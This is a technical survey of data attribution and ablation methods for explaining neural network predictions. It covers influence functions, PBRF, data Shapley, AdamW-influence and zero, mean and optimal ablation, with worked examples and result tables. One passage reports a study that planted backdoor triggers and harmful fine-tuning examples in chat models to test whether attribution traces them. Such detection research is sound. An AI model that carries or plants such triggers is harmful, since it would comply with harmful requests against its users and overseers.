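The backward pass is the main computational burden. Each query needs its own, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. For one query on CIFAR-10, this is far faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, which took 20 to 100 times as long as a training run. A thousand queries would take as long as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, while the time needed for TRAK or EK-FAC would hardly change.

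*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPELL, which needs fewer backward passes because one pass can measure any weighted combination of queries. SPELL measures a few well-chosen combinations, each requiring an additional forward pass, and estimates the individual scores from them. For 500 queries on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data removed, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.91 using 500 separate backward passes. SPELL scored 0.34 with 50 passes and 0.45 with 100. On a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the corresponding scores were 0.995, 0.39 and 0.55. SPELL did better than other ways of using the same number of passes, but its scores were much lower than MAGIC's, and the paper does not compare it with EK-FAC or TRAK.

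### Data Shapley in one training run

Data Shapley usually requires many retrainings because it averages an example's contribution over different subsets of the data. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) instead applies the Shapley formula to each update, dividing the fall in validation loss among the examples in the batch. An example's value is the sum of its shares over the run, so the values of all examples add up to the total fall in validation loss.

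If the loss were linear over each step, each example's share would equal its TracIn term. Curvature changes the shares. In the regression, suppose we take a step of size 0.03 on all three points from θ = 0, with (2, 4) as the validation example. The TracIn terms are 0.08, 0.32 and 1.44, which add up to 1.84, but the loss falls by only 1.73 because it gets less steep as θ moves. The Shapley formula divides the shortfall among the points, so their shares become 0.075, 0.302 and 1.357.

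The method takes much less computation than retraining, and its values describe the model that the developer actually trained. But every step starts from the parameters of the full run, so the values do not show how an early example changed what the model could learn from later ones. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the validation data must be available before training starts, so the method cannot answer a query that nobody anticipated. The original version also assumes plain gradient descent and, according to *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026), does not carry over directly to Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter.

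### Linking a fine-tuned model to its pretraining data

A user may want to know which pretraining document a fine-tuned model learned a fact from. If fine-tuning replaced the output layer, for example to sort texts into two classes, the new model can no longer predict words, so the gradient of the pretraining loss is undefined for it. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid this by computing the gradient of the pretraining loss on the pretrained model and the gradient of the fine-tuned model's output on the fine-tuned model (*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*).

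They assume that fine-tuning keeps the parameters close to their pretrained values, and represent this with a penalty of strength α on the squared distance between the two. The influence of pretraining example z on query q is then

∇ℓ(q; θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ_pt)

where "pt" marks the pretrained model and "ft" the fine-tuned one. Reading from the right, the first two terms give the shift in the pretrained parameters if z were absent, as in an ordinary influence function. The next term determines how much of that shift survives fine-tuning. With α = 1, a direction in which the fine-tuning loss has a curvature of 4 passes on a fifth of the shift, and a direction with a curvature of 0.01 passes on 99%. As in SOURCE, the second stage erases most in the directions where its own loss is sharply curved.

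Unlike SOURCE, the method needs only the two finished models, but it relies on the penalty to approximate a fine-tuning run that usually had no such penalty. Bao and colleagues compute both inverses with EK-FAC, whose matrices take up 3 to 5.25 times as much space as the corresponding weights. To avoid computing a gradient for every pretraining document, they first select candidates whose embeddings resemble the query's, so they never score an influential document whose embedding does not. The method did better than an ordinary influence function on their test of tracing facts to documents. They also applied it to dolly-v2-3b, a public instruction-following model.

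### The 2026 study of errors

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues examined why methods that follow the training run make mistakes. They measured the true effect of a training example by leaving it out of a single update, repeating the rest of the run unchanged and recording the change in loss on validation examples. They tested 200 examples in each of two small networks trained on MNIST digits, and 50 each in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters.

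They divide the errors into three groups. Configuration errors arise when the attribution formula describes a different training procedure from the one actually used. Algorithm errors come from approximations such as the straight-line estimate, and system errors come from rounding and other variations in the hardware's calculations.

The most important configuration error was assuming the wrong optimiser. Existing formulas assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but developers train most modern models with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to set the direction and size of each update. An example therefore affects later updates through these averages as well as through the parameters. Deng and colleagues derived a new formula, AdamW-influence, which tracks an example's effect on the parameters and both averages. The table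 shows the rank correlation between estimated and true effects for models trained with AdamW.

| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻⁴ | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
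| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Deng and colleagues also tested the reverse case by training the fully connected network with SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻³. The SGD formula scored 0.71 and AdamW-influence scored 0.05, which supports the explanation that the improvement comes from matching the formula to the optimiser.

After this correction, almost all the remaining error was in the estimated parameter shift, and system errors were small. The error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the omitted update and the end of training. For updates very near the end, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested.

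Lowering the learning rate does little to solve the problem, however. For the fully connected network, the estimates reached a correlation of 0.95 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but the network trained for only 78 steps. AdamW moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the network barely changed in the run where the estimates were most accurate.

Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the straight-line approximation. MAGIC also uses one, yet it scored above 0.9 in the tests that removed 1% of the data. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC, and the tests of the two methods differ, but part of the gap may come from differences between the methods themselves. AdamW-influence estimates curvature from gradients and, for most of the models, follows only a random selection of parameters, while MAGIC uses exact derivatives and smooth training.

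The first of two other useful remedies is a formula that estimates, without retraining, how large the error is for each example. On the MNIST networks, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error, so a researcher could use them to identify unreliable scores.

The second is to look only a few steps ahead. Deng and colleagues used the scores to choose training examples during the run, according to how much each would lower the validation loss K steps later. In the fully connected network, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. Longer horizons capture more of an example's effect but also accumulate more error, which builds up more slowly when the steps are smaller. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on half of the candidate examples, short-horizon selection with AdamW-influence gave a test perplexity (a measure of prediction error)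 of 1.89. Selection based on the full run gave 1.96, short-horizon selection with the SGD formula gave 2.03, and TracIn gave 2.15.

AdamW-influence takes about three times as much memory and computation as the SGD formula. Random projection makes the SGD formula practical for large models, but it does not work with AdamW's separate scaling of each parameter, so AdamW-influence follows a random selection of parameters instead. For the language models, Deng and colleagues averaged the scores from ten such selections.

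## Why influence estimates can be wrong

Koh and Liang's estimates matched retraining well for one small convolutional network. Other researchers have since tested deeper networks, language models and groups of examples, and often found a much worse match. Some of the mismatches come from errors in the estimates, and others arise because the formula and the retraining test measure different things.

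### Deep networks and unfinished training

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) first tested a network that classified irises by species from a few measurements and was small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They removed one training example at a time, continued training from the existing parameters, and compared the actual change in a test flower's loss with the estimated change. The rank correlation between the two was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when they trained it without. Widening the layers from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Deeper networks had more sharply curved losses, and the linear estimate of the parameter shift became less accurate.

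They then tested larger image networks. For each network, they chose the test picture with the highest loss and the 40 training pictures with the highest scores for it. The table shows the rank correlations between these scores and the results of retraining, for networks trained with weight decay.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | not tested |
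| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The correlation also depended on the choice of query. For a CIFAR-10 image with a typical loss, it was only 0.09 for ResNet-50. Weight decay did not always help, since ResNet-18 reached a correlation of 0.69 on CIFAR-10 without it.

Basu and colleagues also repeated Koh and Liang's test on the small convolutional network with training images from lower in the ranking, around the 30th percentile of scores. The correlation fell sharply. These images are harder to rank because their scores are similar, but the result shows that accuracy at the top of a ranking is little evidence of accuracy in the rest.

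On ImageNet, the correlations for two test pictures were below 0.15. However, when Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one of these pictures changed by 0.68. Their retraining lasted two passes as well, so the extra training could easily have hidden the effect of removing one image among 1.2 million. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues later re-examined the experiments and metrics behind the claim of fragility in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023).

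### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues offered a different reply in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They split the difference between an influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because retraining starts from random values, while the formula describes a small move away from the trained parameters. A network with many good minima may end up in a different one.
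- The proximity gap comes from damping's pull towards the trained parameters, which retraining does not have.
- The non-convergence gap appears when the original training stopped early. Retraining then also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The linearisation error comes from using a straight line to predict the effect of a complete removal.
- The solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product only approximately.

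The three-point regression from earlier illustrates the non-convergence gap. Suppose training stops at θ = 1. If we then remove the point (1, 1) and train to the minimum, θ rises by 0.692 to 1.692. Training to the minimum with all three points would have raised θ to 1.643, so only 0.049 of the rise is due to removing the point. At θ = 1 the model fits that point exactly, so its gradient is zero and the influence function gives it a score of zero. That score is much closer than 0.692 to the effect on a fully trained model, which is 0.049.

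Bae, Ng and colleagues call the first three parts gaps, not errors, because they reflect a difference in the question. They define the question that the formula does answer through the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θₛ be the trained parameters, whether or not training had finished, and let f(x; θ) be the model's output on x. For the removal of example z, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

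(1/n) × [sum over all examples i of Dᵢ(f(xᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θₛ))] − (1/n) × ℓ(z; θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence. If we write the loss on example i as a function ℓᵢ of the model's output, the divergence between a new output u and an old output v is

Dᵢ(u, v) = ℓᵢ(u) − ℓᵢ(v) − ∇ℓᵢ(v)ᵀ(u − v)

The Bregman divergence is the gap between the loss at u and a straight-line prediction of that loss from v. For half the squared error, it equals ½(u − v)². For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, it measures how far the probabilities at u are from those at v. In both cases the true label cancels out.

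The first term therefore keeps the predictions on the training data close to what they were, the second raises the loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters near θₛ. The PBRF is thus the trained model adjusted to fit z worse while changing as little else as possible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for the PBRF. The formula is exact for the rate of change, but using it to estimate the effect of removing z completely is still an extrapolation. In the fully trained regression with λ = 1, removing the third point shifts the PBRF's θ by −0.402, while the influence function gives −0.189.

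Bae, Ng and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from the training data of a range of models to see which of the five parts mattered most. For logistic regression, all five parts were small. For neural networks, the three gaps were the largest parts, and in a small language model the non-convergence gap was the largest. The table shows rank correlations between influence estimates and three versions of the actual change in test loss, for networks trained on MNIST.

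| Network | Retrained from the start | Retrained from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These figures are rough because they come from only 20 removals, and noise between training runs probably lowers the values in the two retraining columns. Even so, the estimates tracked the PBRF much better than they tracked retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues found no strong link between depth and the size of the errors, unlike Basu and colleagues.

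The PBRF's usefulness depends on what the scores are for. A developer looking for mislabelled examples does not need exact leave-one-out effects, and Bae, Ng and colleagues found that the PBRF can identify such examples. Researchers can also test new approximations against it, because they can compute it without repeating the whole training run. But a publisher cannot use it to find out whether a model trained without its books would still have written a certain passage. The PBRF starts from a model that has already learned from the books, so it does not account for what the model could have learned from other texts instead.

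Stronger damping reduces the linearisation and solver errors, which brings the estimate closer to the PBRF. But it also widens the proximity gap, which moves the PBRF further from the result of retraining. A more accurate estimate of the PBRF can therefore be less relevant to retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions, but the PBRF also doesn't measure the effect of retraining, which was the original question.

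### Fine-tuned language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reached a more negative conclusion. In their paper, which appeared in the Findings of the EMNLP conference in 2025, they fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They then ran three tests:

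- They mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones and checked whether the scores traced a harmful answer to the harmful examples.
- They trained on data with several classes, such as emotions or types of arithmetic problem, and checked whether the scores traced an answer to training examples of the same class.
- They planted backdoors, which are trigger phrases that make the model comply with harmful requests, and checked whether the scores traced a triggered answer to examples with the same trigger.

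The table shows how often each method, applied to Llama 2, found an example of the expected kind. DataInf is a fast approximation for models fine-tuned with LoRA. Similarity compares the model's hidden activations at the last token.

| Test | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
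| Five emotions | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Ten ways of rewriting a sentence | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Ten types of arithmetic problem | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoors, one trigger | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
| Backdoors, five triggers | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

Li and colleagues give three reasons why influence estimates can be wrong. First, they argue that the inverse Hessian is hard to approximate in large models, and that damping makes it almost the same as the identity matrix. Second, they found that the scores' accuracy varied during fine-tuning, so it is unclear which version of the model to use. Third, and most basic, a change in parameters need not match a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless examples moved the parameters by the same distance (0.13) as fine-tuning it on harmful ones, but harmful requests succeeded 0.5% of the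 time after the harmless fine-tuning and 91% of the time after the harmful fine-tuning.

This last comparison is not evidence against the influence function, because it measures distance but not direction. The influence score multiplies the parameter shift by the query's gradient, so two shifts of equal length in different directions can have very different scores.

Li and colleagues' argument about damping is also incomplete. They reason that a LoRA model's Hessian has low rank, so it is flat in almost every direction. Damping does make the inverse uniform in those flat directions, but with the Gauss-Newton matrix, the training gradients lie entirely in the curved ones. With λ = 0.1, the damped inverse multiplies a flat direction by 10 and a direction with curvature 10 by only 0.099.

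The experiments left out K-FAC and EK-FAC, which estimate curvature better. LiSSA ran for 10 iterations, although it often needs thousands. Its results are almost identical to those of the plain dot product, as we would expect if it had barely started to converge. DataInf replaces the inverse of the average curvature with the average of the inverses. For two examples with curvatures of 1 and 9 and λ = 1, the correct value is 1/6, or 0.17, but DataInf gives 0.30.

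The 0.1% result for rare harmful examples is also far below the 8% expected from random choice, so something pushed harmless examples to the top. Unscaled dot products may be the reason, because they favour examples with large gradients. Li and colleagues did not test scores that correct for gradient size, such as TrackStar's.

Li and colleagues judged methods by whether the training examples they chose shared a category with the test example, not by the effect of removing those examples, and this suits a similarity method. They also fine-tuned new models on each method's top choices. On the emotion and sentence-rewriting data, the examples that similarity chose produced better models. This suggests that similarity found more useful training data, but not that removing those examples would have changed the original answers most. In Liu and colleagues' removal tests on fine-tuned language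 models, EK-FAC's scores were moderately correlated with the actual effects. Li and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence against using approximations that need little compute to find examples of the same category, but they don't show how well influence functions work with accurate curvature.

### Groups of examples

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up their individual scores. This estimate can be very inaccurate when the examples provide the model with the same information.

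Suppose we fit y = θx to the point (1, 0) and two identical points at (10, 10). The best θ is 200/201, or 0.995. If we remove one copy, θ falls only to 0.990 because the other copy keeps the line close to (10, 10). If we remove both, θ falls to 0. The influence function estimates a shift of −0.0025 for each copy and −0.005 for the pair, which is about 200 times too small. The cause is again leverage, since the two copies supply 200 of the total curvature of 201. Correcting each copy for its own leverage changes the estimate for the pair only to −0.0099, because each correction still includes the other copy in the curvature. Recomputing the curvature without the pair gives the exact shift.

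A ranking of single examples can therefore miss the most influential group, and checking every group is impossible because ten photographs can be chosen from 10,000 in about 3 × 10³³ ways. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) studies an adaptive method that removes the most influential example, refits the model, recalculates all the scores and repeats. This works for the duplicates because removing the first copy raises the second's effect from 0.005 to 0.990. The paper also shows that refitting can help when the effects of two examples partly cancel.

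The adaptive method can still fail because it never restores a point it has removed. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives an example with five points, where the goal is to find the three whose removal changes a fitted slope most. One point has the largest effect on its own, so the method removes it first. But the best set is three other points, none of which stands out alone, and removing them together makes the line flat.

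Large effects can also cancel within a group. If two halves of a group have effects of +5 and −5, their sum is zero, the same as for a group with no effect. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured the spread of scores within each group and found that groups with more spread tended to have larger errors. It then split each group into two clusters and adjusted the weight of each cluster's contribution to account for the curvature lost when the group is removed.

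They tested this by removing 30% of the data from a logistic regression that tells dogs from fish. R², the share of variation in the true effects that the estimates explain, rose from 0.89 with one adjustable weight for the whole group to 0.95 with two. For a ResNet-9 with 1% of its data removed, R² rose less, from 0.965 to 0.975. The true effects were computed with the PBRF, so the test does not measure how well the corrected estimates would predict retraining. The plain sums already ranked these groups accurately, but the groups were random, so they were unlikely to consist mainly of duplicates.

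### Disagreement between methods

Two methods that measure the same influence well should rank training examples similarly. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from separate models, or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets each and scored 1,000 documents for every combination.

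Rankings from different families of methods agreed little, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was close to zero. The pattern was similar for all the models. In a close reading of 60 comparisons, Schoenegger and Roth found that BM25 often matched texts because they shared a prompt template, while gradient and embedding methods more often matched texts with the same structure or type of answer. Some methods also grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, although these topics are unrelated.

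Even within the gradient family, methods with and without the Hessian had almost no rank correlation. Schoenegger and Roth nevertheless conclude that these methods largely agree on which of two documents matters more, because they could often use one method's scores to predict which of two random documents the other ranked higher. However, they fitted the prediction rule separately for each query, and the rule can reverse the order, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would pass. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a Kendall correlation (the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order) of either +0.5 or −0.5. If accuracy is high but the average correlation is near zero, the methods probably agree on some queries and give reversed rankings on others.

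The study did not measure actual influence, so it cannot show which method is right. Its Hessian method, like DataInf, was an approximation. Bao and colleagues preselected candidates by embedding similarity, and the results still suggest caution about doing so. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing the fast method from the same family as the slower one.

### Checks before trusting a ranking

The following checks start with those that need the least computation. The worked figures are invented.

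1. Run the solver for twice as many steps, or with larger batches. If the top examples change, it has not converged.

2. Divide the damping by ten and multiply it by ten. Suppose example A's score is 2/(4 + λ), because it acts in a sharp direction, and example B's is 0.1/(0.01 + λ), because it acts in a flat one. With λ = 0.1, B leads by 0.91 to 0.49. With λ = 1, A leads by 0.40 to 0.10. If the order depends on λ in this way, the researcher needs a reason for choosing one value over the other.

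3. Compare the ranking with those from BM25 and embedding similarity. If the top examples are the same, the gradients may have added little. If they differ, the removal test below can help decide between them.

4. Look for near-copies of the top examples and score them as a group, recomputing the curvature without them.

5. Train the model again with a different random seed and recompute the scores. Two random lists of 20 photographs out of 10,000 would share 0.04 photographs on average, so an overlap of ten is strong agreement. If the lists barely overlap, the ranking may still describe the deployed model, but it does not describe the training procedure in general. Averaging over several seeds is then safer.

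6. Remove the top-scored examples, retrain, and compare the result with the removal of an equally large random set. For the dog picture, suppose that ten networks trained without the top 100 photographs have an average loss of 0.35, and ten trained without 100 random photographs have an average of 0.23. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.03, the standard error of the difference is 0.013, so a difference of 0.12 is clearly not noise. Part of it could arise simply because the top 100 are mostly dogs, so the random set should contain the same number of photographs from each class. For a model that is too large to retrain, the researcher can run this test on a smaller model or on the fine-tuning stage alone, although the result may not carry over to the full model.

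## Ablating a hidden unit

When the researcher fixed the activation of unit 37 at zero, the loss on the dog picture rose by 0.47. Fixing the activation at another value would have changed the loss by a different amount.

### The procedure

1. Choose the unit, such as a neuron or a feature map. In a language model it may also be an attention head, which is a part of a layer that moves information between words.

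2. Choose the replacement value, such as zero or the unit's average activation.

3. Choose the inputs. A single query shows what one prediction depends on, while a test set shows what the network depends on in general. If the researcher uses the effects to pick the most important units, she should measure the effect of removing those units on new inputs, because some of them may have ranked highly by chance.

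4. Choose the outcome. It can be the loss, a logit, the accuracy over all classes or the accuracy for one class. She can compare the network's output either with the correct labels or with its own original output. The second comparison also counts changes to predictions that were already wrong.

5. Run the network with and without the replacement, leaving every weight as it is, and subtract.

6. Do the same for random units in the same layer. In the animal classifier, the researcher can simply ablate all 100 hidden units. If the loss rises by 0.03 on average and by more than 0.40 for only two of them, unit 37 stands out. For a group of ten units, she would draw many random groups of ten.

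The random units should come from the same layer because ablation does more harm in some layers than in others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested three image classifiers and found that ablations did more harm in early layers than in later ones in all three. A typical early unit could therefore look important when compared with units drawn from the whole network.

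### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Suppose unit 37 has activations of 4, 5, 5 and 6 on four photographs and an outgoing weight of 2 to the "dog" logit. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the average, 5.

| Activation | Added to the logit | Fall in the logit, zero ablation | Fall in the logit, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | −2 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
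| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 2 |

Zero ablation measures the effect of deleting the unit, which removes everything it adds to the logit, including the part that is the same for every photograph. Mean ablation leaves out that constant part and measures how much the network uses the differences between photographs that the unit detects. The constant part, 10, could equally have been included in the logit's bias, so a unit can have a large effect under zero ablation and still carry little information about what is in the photograph.

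Resample ablation replaces the unit's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen input. For the first photograph, the replacement is 4, 5, 5 or 6, and the logit rises by 0, 2, 2 or 4. The average rise is 2, the same as under mean ablation, but individual changes can be larger. Over all four photographs, the average squared change in the logit is 2 for mean ablation, 4 for resample ablation and 102 for zero ablation.

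*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the harm from replacing a unit's value into two parts, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information that the unit carried about the input, and only this part shows how much that information mattered. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which can make later layers process the input as if it were a different one or produce combinations of activations that never occurred in training. If unit 37 detects floppy ears and its replacement value comes from a photograph of a cat, the later layers lose the evidence of floppy ears and also receive false evidence that they are absent.

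Zero, mean and resample ablation all replace the unit's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current input, so they delete all of the unit's information about that input. Adding random noise to the activation deletes only part of this information, as does counterfactual ablation, which takes the activation from a version of the same input in which the researcher has changed only the relevant detail, such as a name in a sentence. Counterfactual ablation keeps spoofing low because the two inputs are otherwise alike, but researchers have to devise altered inputs for every new task, and for some tasks no suitable alteration exists.

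### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose the constant that does the least harm. Let M(x) be the model's usual output on input x, and M(x; a) its output when the chosen component has the fixed value a. The optimal constant a* is the value of a that minimises

average over inputs x of loss(M(x; a), M(x))

The remaining loss is the component's importance. No other replacement that ignores the input gives a lower average loss. A random replacement's expected loss is the average of the losses for the constants it might draw, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term.

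In the example above, if the loss is the squared change in the logit, the optimal constant is 5, which is also the mean. The optimal constant and the mean can differ when later layers are not linear. Suppose a unit has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the next unit passes on only the amount above 4, so its outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 4. Fixing the first unit at zero or at its mean of 2 makes every output 0, for an average squared error of 4. Fixing it at 5 makes every output 1 and lowers the error to 3.

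There is no formula for a* in a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent, keeping the model's parameters fixed.

They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" (the right answer is "John"). They ablated each attention head and each MLP block (the part of a layer that contains its neurons) and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. For the median component, the table shows how large the optimal gap was relative to each method's gap. It also shows how well each method's ranking of components matched that of counterfactual ablation.

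| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson's argument implies that any ablation effect above the optimal gap is spoofing, because the optimal constant contains no more information about the input than other constants do. For the typical component, almost nine tenths of the zero-ablation effect would then come from the replacement rather than the missing information.

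The choice of replacement value can also change conclusions about whole groups of components. Earlier researchers had worked out by hand which parts of GPT-2 small perform the name task. To test such a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare the resulting predictions with the full model's. Under mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, an automated search found smaller circuits that came 84% to 85% closer to the full model's predictions than the handmade circuit did, which made the handmade circuit look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% closer, so most of the apparent fault may have come from the values used to replace the missing parts.

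Li and Janson found a similar difference when they looked for the components of GPT-2 XL that recall facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They hid the subject of each sentence, restored the original output of a few layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. They first hid the subject with random noise, which is the usual method. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word then recovered 20.2%, and restoring windows of five layers centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. When they used an optimal constant instead, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%, so the important layers stood out much more clearly.

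Optimal ablation doesn't work for a single query, because the best constant is then the unit's original activation and the effect is always zero. If most of the test photographs show dogs, the constant can push the network towards "dog" and make the unit look dispensable. The inputs therefore have to vary in whatever the unit might detect. The researcher also has to fit a new constant for each component and task, while zero ablation needs no preparation.

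### Memorising networks

Morcos and colleagues found that image classifiers withstand the deletion of fewer hidden units if they have memorised their training data. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. For some copies of each network, they shuffled a fraction of the labels so that the network could fit those examples only by memorising them.

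They then removed units one after another in random order and recorded the accuracy after each removal. In the fully connected network they removed units from all layers, and in the other two they removed feature maps from the last three layers. Because nobody can predict a random label for a new picture, they measured accuracy on the training data, where every network started near 100%. Accuracy fell faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels, although shuffling a larger fraction of the labels did not always make it fall faster.

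Morcos and colleagues also tested random combinations of units, in case single units were special in some way. They added noise to all the units at once, scaled to how much each unit's activation normally varied, and gradually increased it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on shuffled labels were again more easily disturbed.

Shuffled labels are an extreme case, but Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the starting values, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that did best on new pictures withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Across 96 training settings in another experiment, resistance to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new pictures. Settings chosen by this measure alone were on average about one percentage point less accurate than the best setting.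 Ablation could therefore help to choose between models when there is too little labelled data for a separate test set, though Morcos and colleagues caution that they tried this only on simple datasets.

Dropout turns off a random share of the units at each training step. Networks trained with it withstood ablation up to that share, but beyond it the ones trained on shuffled labels deteriorated quickly. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network can withstand dropout by keeping just enough copies of each piece of information. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, made networks more resistant across the whole range of ablation.

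All these ablations set activations to zero. Morcos and colleagues also tried replacing activations with their mean on CIFAR-10 and found this significantly more damaging, the opposite of what the GPT-2 results would suggest. The type of unit may explain the difference. Units in the image networks, like those in the animal classifier, can output exactly zero, so later layers have often received zeros in training, while a unit may rarely output its mean. Attention heads have no such default output. Neither study tested this explanation, but the disagreement shows that a result about replacement values in one kind of network may not hold in another.

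### Selective units

Researchers often look for units that respond to one recognisable thing, on the assumption that such units do the important work. Morcos and colleagues tested the assumption with a selectivity index. If μ is a unit's average activation for the class that excites it most and ν is its average activation for all other classes, the index is

(μ − ν) / (μ + ν)

A unit whose activation averages 6 for dogs and 2 for other animals has a selectivity index of 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

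Selective units were no more important than others. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in test loss after its removal was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less harm. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may give a misleading picture of how a network works. They added that they had measured selectivity only for classes, and that a unit may instead be selective for a feature that many classes share, such as fur.

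### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that the average accuracy over all classes hides the damage to individual classes. They trained AlexNet to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A fall of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by 0.06 points.

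Removing another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, more than half of the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed. Yet in the three layers Zhou and colleagues examined, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. They also removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

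The largest of 365 changes will be sizeable even if a unit's effects are random. Suppose removing a unit changes one result in ten for each class, from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right. With 200 test photographs per class, the worst class would lose about 7 points by chance. Falls of 23 or 50 points are far too large to arise this way, but some of those just above 10 might. As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues removed random combinations of units instead of single ones, and the largest fall in any class was generally smaller.

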